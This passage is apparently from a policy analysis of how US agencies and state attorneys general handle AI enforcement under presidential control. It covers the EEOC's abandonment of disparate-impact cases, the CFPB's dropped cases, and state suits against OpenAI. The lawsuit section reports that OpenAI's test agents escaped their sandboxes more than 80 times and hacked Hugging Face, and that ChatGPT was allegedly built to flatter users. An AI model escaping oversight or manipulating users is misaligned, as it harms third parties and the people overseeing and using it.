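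Trump gained control of the SEC without having to fire anyone. Gensler and another Democrat had resigned by inauguration day in 2025, and the last Democrat, Caroline Crenshaw, left in January 2026 after her term had expired. That left three Republicans on a five-seat commission.

### What changes when AI developers sell shares

Until recently, the SEC had limited contact with frontier developers because most of them were private companies or parts of larger ones. That is changing now that Anthropic has filed an S-1 to sell shares to the public. SEC staff normally send a company several rounds of questions about such a filing, and the company cannot complete the sale until the SEC declares the filing effective. The SEC publishes the questions only after the review, so investors could not easily tell a politically motivated delay from a careful review.

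David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director since May 2026, said in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures, but he did not name any companies (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Investors were worried about circular deals, in which, for example, a chipmaker invests in a developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The SEC has no rule specifically about AI disclosure. Its staff issued a statement in 2024 on how existing requirements apply, and an advisory committee recommended further disclosures in December 2025, but neither created a rule, according to *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (EconoTimes, 2026).

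The SEC could find it easier than the FTC to bring a case over the hacking incidents of 2026. Investors have more obvious reasons than most chatbot users to care about safe testing, since a break-in can lead to lawsuits and government restrictions. The SEC can also seek a penalty for a first violation, which can be as large as the defendant's gain. For a company selling billions of dollars of shares, such a penalty is a far greater threat than an FTC order about future conduct.

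But the SEC would still need to identify a misleading statement. Anthropic had disclosed its four break-ins before it began pitching its shares, and it warns about the FTC investigation in its S-1. So a case would have to rely on an important fact that the company left out.

### Hiring software and disparate impact

The EEOC enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also enforces similar laws on age and disability. A rejected applicant can file a complaint, called a charge, with the agency. The EEOC investigates and, if it finds discrimination, must try to negotiate a settlement before suing a private employer.

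Title VII covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, while disparate impact occurs when an apparently neutral practice excludes one group more than another and the employer cannot justify it. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), in which the company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. Congress added disparate impact to Title VII in 1991.

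A disparate-impact case has up to three steps. Suppose hiring software advances 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, and federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat anything below four-fifths as evidence of disparate impact. The employer must then show that what the software measures is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the women can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective method with a smaller gap.

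Disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof of intent, matter for AI because hiring software can exclude people without anyone intending it, for instance by copying managers' past decisions. Cases with clear evidence of intent are unusual. In one, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 after the EEOC alleged that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. Because the alleged age limits were explicit, the EEOC didn't need to rely on disparate impact.

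Under its Democratic chair, Charlotte Burrows, the EEOC started an initiative on algorithmic fairness in 2021 and published guidance on hiring software in 2023. That September, it made employers' use of AI a priority in its enforcement plan for the next five years.

### How the EEOC gave up disparate-impact cases

In January 2025, Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, Burrows and Jocelyn Samuels, and the general counsel, Karla Gilbride. Two of the five commissioners remained, one short of a quorum, so the agency could not exercise many of its powers, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The 2023 enforcement plan remained formally in force because only a majority vote with a quorum could change it.

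The EEOC changed its practice without a vote. In April 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Executive Order 14281). Seyfarth explained that the order required the EEOC to end investigations and dismiss lawsuits based on the theory. Andrea Lucas, a Republican and Trump's choice as acting chair, promised in May to comply. A September memo told EEOC offices to close all pending charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of that month, 2LT International News reported. Workers could still sue on their own, but without the help of the EEOC's investigators or subpoenas.

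The agency also took down its guidance on AI hiring tools, although National Law Review pointed out that this does not repeal the law. The missing quorum therefore delayed new policies and large lawsuits but did little to stop the acting chair from ending existing work.

The Senate confirmed a second Republican, Brittany Panuccio, in October 2025, which restored the quorum. On June 4, 2026, the EEOC replaced its old enforcement plan with the *National Enforcement Plan* (2026). The new plan describes the agency as part of the executive branch and commits it to using its discretion to "advance the Administration's policy objectives". It also commits the EEOC not to start or continue any disparate-impact lawsuit, and cites Trump's order as a reason. The plan does not mention AI.

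Without Trump's firings, the EEOC probably would not have adopted the new plan. Samuels's term ran until July 2026 and Burrows's until 2028. Together with Kalpana Kotagal, the Democrat whom Trump left in place, they would have held three of the five seats when the EEOC adopted the plan. Lucas could still have managed the staff and set a different tone, but she would have needed a Democratic vote to withdraw the 2023 priorities. At the FTC, by contrast, Republicans were about to gain a majority anyway.

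### The Justice Department's opinion

Five days after the EEOC adopted its plan, the Justice Department issued a legal opinion supporting it. Lucas had asked in February whether disparate-impact liability, as the EEOC applied it, was constitutional. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it was not, because employers who fear liability will make decisions based on race to avoid statistical gaps. In the office's view, disparate impact should lead to liability only when it indicates a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Most selection procedures, including aptitude tests, would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary.

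The worry about employers' incentives has some basis. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. But the presumption in favor of employers is hard to reconcile with the 1991 law, which requires employers to show that a practice is job-related. Burrows, writing as a private scholar in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), argued that the law forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer with a good test has nothing to fear. Many employers might still prefer to even out the numbers between groups rather than pay for a study to prove that their test is good.

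The Office of Legal Counsel speaks for the Attorney General, so under Executive Order 14215 its opinion probably binds the EEOC's staff, though not judges. Lucas requested the opinion herself, so there is no sign that the Justice Department imposed it on the agency.

The EEOC is now moving to eliminate tools for finding disparities. It has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July 2026, it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Those reports can help investigators decide which employers to examine, though they don't show who applied or whom a program rejected.

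### What the EEOC still does about AI

The EEOC's choice of cases changed much more than the number of lawsuits it filed. DeGroff, Scroggins and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Seyfarth, counted 97 lawsuits in the year to September 2026, compared with 93 the year before and 96 in the last full year under Biden. The EEOC filed 16 suits involving religion, a substantial increase, and several on behalf of white or American-born workers. About 70 percent of its suits concerned a single person, whereas biased software tends to affect many applicants at once.

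The EEOC can still pursue intentional discrimination through AI, and Seyfarth expects any such charge to receive priority and extra attention from managers. An employer that set a program to favor applicants of any one race could therefore face a lawsuit, but the agency would be unlikely to act if the program produced the same result by accident.

### Product safety and communications

The CPSC can set safety standards for household goods, order recalls and seek penalties from companies that fail to report dangerous defects. These powers cover a toy or an appliance that contains AI if the product could injure someone, but they are much less suited to a chatbot that runs only on a website. The agency's staff published a report on AI in consumer products in 2021, but the CPSC has not issued a safety standard for AI. Trump fired its three Democratic commissioners in May 2025. One of the two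 remaining Republicans left that August, and Peter Feldman then ran the agency alone. The CPSC had done so little work on AI before these changes that it offers almost no evidence about the effect of presidential control.

The FCC regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks. Its clearest power over AI concerns robocalls. In February 2024, it ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law, so callers generally need consent to use one. It then fined a political consultant $6 million over calls that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. In August 2024, it proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI, according to The Verge's *The FCC proposes requiring robocallers to disclose when they’re using AI*.

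Acting on a directive from President Trump, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said in September 2025 that the agency might be able to override some state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* (2025)). The FCC then asked for comments on the idea as part of an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks.

In his December order on state AI laws, Trump told Carr to begin a second proceeding, on a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Carr told senators that the FCC would do so and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. He also testified that the FCC was not an independent agency, because its statute does not protect commissioners from being fired.

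The FCC's legal argument is weak. The FCC can override state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services, but a law on AI-generated endorsements or automated rent-setting doesn't prevent that. Twenty-three attorneys general said that none of the laws at issue was "remotely related" to operating telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that Congress had never given the FCC this authority.

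### Presidential priorities or the agencies' own laws

| Agency | For-cause clause in its statute | Members since January 2025 | AI work that continued or began | AI work that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | No | Democrats resigned or reached the end of their terms | Fraud cases; review of AI companies' disclosures | Proposed rule on software that guides investors |
| EEOC | No | Trump fired two Democrats; no quorum until October 2025 | Charges of intentional discrimination | Disparate-impact cases; guidance on hiring software |
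| CPSC | Yes | Trump fired three Democrats | Little | None known |
| FCC | No | Trump fired nobody in 2025 | Inquiry into overriding state AI laws | None known |

The EEOC's change of course is the clearest example of presidential direction. Congress had not changed the law on disparate impact since 1991, and the EEOC brought cases under it even in Trump's first term. In one, a trucking company later paid $500,000 to settle a claim that it had rejected qualified women because of a test with no proven connection to the job. Lucas may have wanted to abandon such cases anyway, but the agency's plan cites the President's order.

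A President can also get an agency to start new work. The FCC had little reason under its statute to study state laws on AI models, but it did so after the White House asked. It will need a court to accept its legal theory before it can override any of them, whereas the EEOC closed its files without needing a court's approval.

The SEC's record fits either explanation. Preventing lies to investors is a central purpose of securities law, and no President is likely to defend people who invent customers or pass off contractors' work as software. A stronger test would be whether the SEC acts against a large developer that has allies in the White House and misled investors in its share sale.

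Like the FTC, the SEC and the EEOC kept the cases that depend on deception or intent and dropped projects that would have held companies responsible for their software's effects on people. A for-cause removal clause does not explain which agencies followed the President's lead, since the EEOC and the FCC never had one. Almost all of these changes also came before the *Slaughter* ruling. By then, Trump had shown that he would fire commissioners, and the chairmen he had chosen largely shared his aims.

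## Evidence that presidential control changes enforcement

Political scientists have studied for more than forty years whether legal independence makes much difference to what agencies do. They found that independent agencies responded to Presidents and Congress long before the Supreme Court ended commissioners' protection from removal.

### Whether independence ever bound agencies

In *Regulatory Performance and Presidential Administration* (1982), the political scientist Terry Moe compared the National Labor Relations Board, the FTC and the SEC under successive postwar Presidents and found that the behavior of all three changed systematically from one administration to the next. Presidents of that period did not think they could freely fire the members of these agencies, so they must have influenced the agencies in other ways, most obviously through appointments.

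In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Barry Weingast and Mark Moran studied Congress instead. In the 1970s the FTC sued oil companies and cereal makers and tried to restrict television advertising to children, and by 1979 many politicians were calling it a runaway agency. Weingast and Moran argued that the FTC had been doing what its Senate oversight subcommittee wanted until the subcommittee changed. Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before. Weingast and Moran measured senators' views using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group. The subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38.

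Weingast and Moran then compared the ratings with the FTC's cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under new consumer laws, such as the Truth in Lending Act, and a smaller share under old ones on fur and wool labels. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran 1983) contains the full analysis, which concerns the mix of cases and so cannot show whether a senator could rescue a particular company. Some of the change that Weingast and Moran credited to Congress may also have come from the chairmen President Richard Nixon appointed during those years to revive the FTC.

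Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan years. Output at all seven changed after events such as a new appointment or a budget cut. Appointments had the largest effect, ahead of budgets, new laws and reorganizations. A President needs the Senate's help to make these appointments, but does not need the power to fire anyone.

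In *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, Datla and Revesz (2013) checked federal agencies' statutes for seven features, including fixed terms, limits on how many members can belong to one party, protection against removal without cause, and the right to go to court without the Justice Department. They found no feature shared by all the agencies considered independent, and concluded that agencies lie on a spectrum of independence.

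Datla and Revesz also argued that the power to fire an agency's head gives the President imperfect control over the agency, because the President has to learn of an unwelcome decision in time to stop it, and firing someone over it is politically damaging. They therefore expected Presidents to influence only a few prominent decisions. On that reasoning, *Slaughter* should make little difference to the FTC's ordinary fraud cases but could affect the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which a President would notice.

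Later research found that the growing distance between the parties had changed how commissions work. Devins and Lewis, in *Not-So Independent Agencies* (2008), noted that a President can often appoint a majority soon after taking office because many commissioners leave before their terms end. A President can also meet a party limit by choosing a member of the other party who agrees with the administration. But Feinstein and Hemel, in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), found that party limits matter more now that the parties are more uniform, because a Republican seat usually goes to a real conservative and a Democratic seat to a real liberal. This suggests that the empty Democratic seats at the FTC are a greater loss than they would have been in 1970.

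The older studies are limited as evidence about *Slaughter* because they cover periods when Presidents rarely tried to fire commissioners. They show how much influence Presidents had without the power to fire commissioners, but not how much that power adds. They also measure totals and types of cases, which a President could leave almost unchanged while protecting one important company.

A change in how an agency handles a single case could reflect direction, access or a change of policy. Direction means that the White House tells the agency what to do. Access means that a company or its lobbyists reach officials who can overrule the people handling the case. A change of policy can happen without either, because new officials may have different views of the law.

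### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The closest comparison with the FTC is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. It enforces a ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance that closely resembles Section 5 of the FTC Act. A single director runs the CFPB, and the president has been able to remove that director at will since *Seila Law* in June 2020.

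| Head of the CFPB | Could the President remove them at will? | New enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Cordray, 2012 to November 2017 | No | Up to 56 a year; about 36 in 2017 |
| Mick Mulvaney (acting), to December 2018 | Yes, as an acting official | 11 in 2018 |
| Kathy Kraninger, to January 2021 | Only from June 2020 | 48 in 2020 |
| Rohit Chopra, October 2021 to February 2025 | Yes | 29 in 2023 |
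| Russell Vought (acting), from February 2025 | Yes | One since the bureau announced new priorities in 2025 |

The power to fire the director changed how quickly a new President could take control of the CFPB. Cordray, a Democrat, stayed for the first ten months of Trump's first term and kept filing cases. Kraninger resigned at Joe Biden's request on the day of his inauguration. Trump fired Chopra on February 1, 2025, twelve days after returning to office. Chopra's five-year term ran until October 2026, so under the old law he could have kept his cases going for another twenty months.

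The number of cases depended more on who ran the bureau than on whether the director was protected from removal. Kraninger brought many of her 48 cases in 2020 after she had lost that protection. The two lowest figures came under Mulvaney and Vought, while each was also White House budget director. This fits Wood and Waterman's finding about appointments.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 1, 2026) that the CFPB had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations of financial companies and dismissed or withdrawn 57 percent of its enforcement cases. The CFPB has started one new case under its new priorities. According to the CFPB's *2025 enforcement lookback*, from February to December 2025 it dropped 19 public cases, resolved seven and kept eight. In another 22 matters, it ended or changed an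 order or promised not to act.

By July 2026 the totals had grown to 23 dismissed cases and at least 23 canceled or modified orders, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Enforcement Actions Derailed Under Trump’s CFPB* (2026). Counts differ partly because people define a case differently. American Banker's *Trump's CFPB has dropped half of all pending litigation* reported that 21 of 38 cases had been dropped, but three of those were disputes over civil investigative demands.

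Canceling settlements is more unusual than dropping lawsuits, because the companies have already agreed to terms. New administrations often drop lawsuits they think are weak. NewsNation's *Trump’s CFPB scraps nearly 2 dozen orders on redlining, illegal fees* reported that the canceled settlements included those with Citibank, which the bureau had accused of discriminating against Armenian-American customers, and U.S. Bank, which it had accused of illegally freezing prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits. In some cases the bureau returned or reduced penalties, according to Americans for Financial Reform.

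The bureau can cancel its own administrative orders, but it needs a judge's approval to undo a court settlement. In 2025 it asked a judge to undo its settlement with Townstone Financial, a Chicago mortgage lender that had paid a $105,000 penalty to settle a discrimination case. The judge refused, although both sides wanted it undone.

### Direction at the CFPB

There is strong evidence that the president directed the bureau's overall policy. GAO's earlier report with the same main title, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), found that the bureau acted largely in response to executive orders when it closed examinations and ended cases, contracts and jobs. Vought works in the White House, so he has little need for instructions from it.

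The evidence is much weaker for individual cases. American Banker saw no clear pattern among the 21 cases the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) dropped, except that they dated from the previous administration and 19 were brought under its former director, Rohit Chopra. That is unsurprising, because he had run the bureau for more than three years and most of its pending cases were probably his. In WTOP's *Trump's CFPB Has Dropped More Than 20 Cases* (2025), senior officials said they were correcting actions the bureau should never have brought. Protect Borrowers (2025), an advocacy group, complained that the bureau usually gave no public explanation and asked whether lobbying had played a part. The lack of explanation makes that suspicion reasonable but does not confirm it.

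Law360's *CashCall Accuses Vought's CFPB Of Settlement Rug Pull* reports that CashCall, a lender trying to reduce a $157 million judgment, accused the CFPB of unfairly abandoning private negotiations. CashCall also claimed that the bureau's top lawyer had at first been angry with it for hiring the appellate attorney Paul Clement. If that is true, its choice of lawyer affected how officials treated it. But CashCall has good reason to present the talks this way because it wants the judgment reduced.

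Courts stopped Vought from dismantling the CFPB. In June 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the firing of nearly two-thirds of the bureau's staff (Berry 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In September a judge ruled that the administration's attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional, after two other judges had reached similar decisions (Berry 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). These rulings protected jobs and funding but did not require the bureau to bring cases. The bureau still lost 679 people, almost 40 percent of its staff, through retirements and voluntary departures between January 2025 and July 2026.

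After Vought was unable to close the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, he began using it. Reiter (2026) wrote in Politico (*The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's curious resurgence*) that the bureau was increasing its supervision of small lenders that serve low-income communities and had issued a rule making it harder for immigrants to borrow. A bureau spokesperson replied that Vought was bringing the agency back within the law.

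The CFPB is a poor guide to how much the FTC's enforcement is likely to fall. Vought told a House panel that the bureau should not "exist in its current form", according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*, whereas Trump has given the FTC new work. But the bureau's record does show that little prevents a President from stopping an agency from bringing cases.

### Meta's attempt to settle

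In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, tried to avoid an antitrust trial that could have forced the company to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC had filed the case in December 2020, during Trump's first term. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg lobbied Trump personally in the weeks before the trial. In late March he offered the FTC $450 million to settle, and Meta later raised its offer to about $1 billion. The FTC had asked for $30 billion, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would accept no less than $18 billion and a binding order.

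Ferguson told The Verge that he would obey a lawful order from Trump to drop the case against Meta but would be very surprised to get one. The trial began on April 14, 2025. In November, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, finding that the FTC had not proved that the company still had a monopoly now that it competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

Zuckerberg therefore had access to the President, but Trump is not known to have given the FTC any direction as a result. Meta had also given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts, so its failure to end the FTC's case is good evidence that money and meetings do not always work. But this is only one example, and a President who wanted to help would have found it unusually difficult. The FTC's lawsuit was more than four years old and the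 trial was days away, so a small settlement would have drawn wide attention. Dropping an investigation before filing a complaint would draw much less.

Ferguson turned down an offer of about $1 billion and then lost at trial, which suggests that a tough settlement demand doesn't always serve the public.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

The most serious recent allegation of improper access involves the Justice Department. In January 2025 it sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest suppliers of wireless networks to American businesses. In late June, less than two weeks before the trial, the department settled and let the purchase go ahead, with HPE agreeing to sell a smaller networking business and license some of Juniper's software.

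HPE had hired consultants with close ties to Trump's circle, including Mike Davis and Arthur Schwartz. In July the department fired two senior antitrust officials, Roger Alford and William Rinner, who had reportedly opposed the settlement. Alford said in a speech the next month that lobbyists had bypassed the antitrust staff by appealing to officials above them. He accused two of the department's leaders, Chad Mizelle and Stanley Woodward, of perverting justice. The department rejected his accusations and defended the settlement on its merits.

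Alford's account deserves weight because he was a Trump appointee who had taken part in the case, although he was also an aggrieved former employee. If he was right, the case shows that people with access to department officials could influence a settlement. He blamed those officials, and there is no public evidence that Trump ordered the settlement.

The Tunney Act of 1974 requires a federal judge to decide whether a settlement of a Justice Department antitrust suit is in the public interest, and requires the company to disclose most of its lobbying over the settlement. In November 2025, Judge Casey Pitts allowed Democratic state attorneys general to join the HPE proceedings and oppose the settlement. Such a review can bring out facts, but its practical effect is limited because a judge who rejects a settlement cannot make the department take the case to trial.

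Congress passed the act after a scandal in which the president certainly tried to direct enforcement. In April 1971 Richard Nixon telephoned Richard Kleindienst, the deputy attorney general, and ordered him to drop an antitrust appeal against the conglomerate ITT. Nixon threatened to fire the head of the antitrust division if the department disobeyed. The public has proof of the order only because Nixon recorded his own conversations. He backed down two days later, after the attorney general warned him of the political risk, and the department settled with ITT that summer.

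Alford complained that lobbyists had appealed to officials above the antitrust division. Since *Slaughter*, a company unhappy with the FTC's terms can similarly appeal to the White House. The Tunney Act does not cover in-house FTC settlements, so no judge would ask how OpenAI or Anthropic had obtained one.

### Media Matters and the FTC

Presidential control could also lead an agency to punish critics. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, reported in November 2023 that ads for major brands had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Several advertisers left, and X sued the group. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand as part of an investigation into whether advertisers and others had illegally organized boycotts. The demand covered documents from the group's legal battle with X, financial records and communications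 with other organizations.

Media Matters sued the FTC, arguing that the demand was retaliation for its journalism. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily barred the agency from enforcing the demand, finding that the group would probably win. She relied partly on hostile remarks about Media Matters by Ferguson and people he later hired, and on evidence that the group had cut back its reporting. The FTC appealed, and in October a divided appeals court panel refused to suspend her order during the appeal.

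Neither ruling found that Trump had asked for the investigation. Musk was working for the White House when the FTC sent the demand, which makes access possible but does not prove it. Ferguson had called for action against advertising boycotts in late 2024, before Trump chose him as chairman, so a change of policy is enough to explain the inquiry. The FTC also pursued the subject in another case in June 2025, when it required the advertising company Omnicom, as a condition of buying a competitor, not to steer clients' money away from publishers because of their political views.

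The case shows that a court can help the target of a CID before the FTC seeks to enforce it. But the target needs evidence of motive to win, and Ferguson's public remarks made that easier to find than usual. An AI company would have a weaker claim if its critics in government had the same motive but said less in public.

### The case for presidential control

Supporters of presidential control rely first on the accountability argument Roberts made in *Slaughter*. The Heritage Foundation (2019) complained that independent agencies routinely frustrate Presidents trying to carry out what they see as their public mandate. The argument works well for the CFPB. Trump appointed Vought, who has openly said what he wants to do with the agency, so a voter who objects knows whom to blame. The argument is weaker for individual cases, which the bureau has rarely explained.

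Presidents of both parties have wanted this control. Biden fired the commissioner of Social Security and the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board. According to an article published by the Federalist Society, a new President needs his own people to carry out his agenda.

A second argument for central control is that the government should have a consistent policy. Datla and Revesz, writing about the Justice Department's control of litigation, noted that people can better predict the government's position when its agencies agree. An AI developer might reasonably want this, since the FTC, the SEC and the Commerce Department can all make demands about the same incident. But central control keeps agencies consistent with one another only while one President is in office, so policy can still change unpredictably. Citibank, for example, signed an order under one President and was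 released from it under the next.

The third argument is that an agency with the President's support can take on more powerful companies. In September 2025, Ferguson's FTC reached a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon, including a $1 billion penalty, over claims that the company had tricked people into Prime subscriptions and made canceling difficult. Amazon had donated to Trump's inauguration. The FTC filed the case under Lina Khan, so it did not begin because of Trump's support, but the settlement is hard to reconcile with a general policy of sparing large technology companies.

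Independence also has a mixed record. Datla and Revesz recount that by the 1960s, critics had concluded that independent agencies made poor decisions and fell under the influence of the industries they regulated, much as other agencies did. In *The independent agency myth* (2023), Devins and Lewis argued that Republicans were wrong to see these agencies as a threat to presidential control and that Democrats were wrong to defend the agencies' expertise by reflex.

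Tighter control may even make it harder for a President to get results. Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, combined a survey of federal executives with more than 115 million personnel records and over 5,000 attempts to write rules under three Presidents. Agencies with low capacity, meaning too few expert and experienced staff, were less likely to finish their rules, even when the President had firm control over them. Bednar also warned that tighter control can make it harder for an agency to hire experienced people.

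His data concern rules, but the reasoning applies even more clearly to suing a frontier developer, because such a lawsuit needs lawyers and technical experts who can work on it for years. The FTC has been shrinking while it takes on an investigation of this kind. Closing a case needs almost no staff, so losing staff hinders a President who wants tougher enforcement far more than one who wants weaker enforcement.

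## Enforcers outside White House control, and what Congress could restore

If the FTC drops a case against an AI company, a state attorney general, whom the President cannot fire, can still sue the company. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and governors, legislators or judges choose the others. By early December 2026, at least eleven states had sued OpenAI, while the FTC was still collecting documents and testimony.

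### What a state attorney general can do that the FTC cannot

Every state bans deceptive business practices, usually in terms close to those of Section 5. The main difference is that many state laws let a court impose civil penalties for a first violation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, plus damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. Judges have wide discretion in counting violations and rarely award the maximum, but even a small fraction of that sum would be more than the FTC could normally obtain in a first case.

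State lawyers can also add older claims such as negligence and public nuisance. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as the safe use of a road. Because the victims need not have bought anything from the defendant, the claim is useful for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, where the FTC would have to prove substantial injury to consumers.

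Attorneys general can demand evidence too. Fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's, asked OpenAI in August 2026 to explain the Hugging Face attack. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24, seven weeks before the FTC sent its own demands.

State power has geographical limits. A judge in Idaho can order OpenAI to change how it treats people in Idaho, but an order that stopped the company from training models in California would be much harder to defend on appeal.

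### The lawsuits against OpenAI

| State | Filed in 2026 | Court | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 1 | State court in Highlands County | Harm to users, especially children, and false claims of safety |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | October 14 | A separate suit in each state's courts | False claims of safety, harm to children, escaped agents |
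| Texas | October 23 | State court | Harmful advice and a chatbot addictive to children |
| California | November 16 | State court in San Francisco | Unsafe testing of models that can hack |

Florida's suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Florida filed the suit in state court, but it spent the summer in federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*) while Florida tried to have it returned. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

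Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The request goes far beyond what the state would need to stop a misleading advertisement. No ruling had been publicly reported by early December.

The eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14 coordinated their cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they use the same lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the states filed separately because each wants a local jury. OpenAI must therefore defend itself in eight courts under eight different laws, and winning one case would not end the others.

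The states' central claim is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when it knew they were not. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to flatter users and imitate human emotion so that people would depend on it, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

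Some states added claims of their own:

- Arizona accuses OpenAI of hiding its failure to secure the sandboxes from which its agents escaped.
- Arkansas brings negligence, nuisance and defective design claims, and relies on a state law that protects the data of children and teenagers.
- Iowa has a separate count about tests of autonomous agents, and seeks higher penalties for harm to older residents.
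- Montana uses its privacy law, which restricts design features that keep minors online longer without consent.

The states want civil penalties, deletion of data, and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specified safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said its review of misbehaving models had found nothing close to the July attack, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). No court is known to have ruled in any of the eight cases by early December.

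In August, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, and the complaints' claims about teenagers may all concern earlier incidents. That timing would help the company argue against an injunction, but it would not excuse earlier false statements. In October, the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

### California's case about testing

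California's suit is the closest to the FTC's investigation. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from experimental models, tested dangerous ones in a flawed environment, and for weeks missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to Bonta, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

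That admission could also be important evidence for the FTC. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. Dozens of escapes would make those assurances look false, though the FTC would still have to show that the assurances mattered to customers.

Bonta chose laws that avoid some of the FTC's difficulties. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, even for a first offense. The public nuisance claim lets the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to remove a continuing danger to other people's computers. Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends beyond land and physical hazards, so this claim is riskier than one about a false statement.

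The complaint also shows a weakness in state investigations. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Suing gave him the right to demand evidence under a judge's supervision, but he had to file before he knew the full number and seriousness of the incidents.

Republican attorneys general brought nine of the eleven suits against the company, even though its president gave millions to a pro-Trump fund. They have their own political motives, since suing a technology company over harm to children is popular and many attorneys general later run for governor. But they have much less reason than Ferguson to worry about whether the White House approves.

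None of the eleven suits names Anthropic as a defendant. Anthropic's absence from Bonta's suit is the most informative, because that case concerns the kind of testing failures that both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. This somewhat supports the view that the public evidence is stronger against OpenAI, although California may still be investigating Anthropic.

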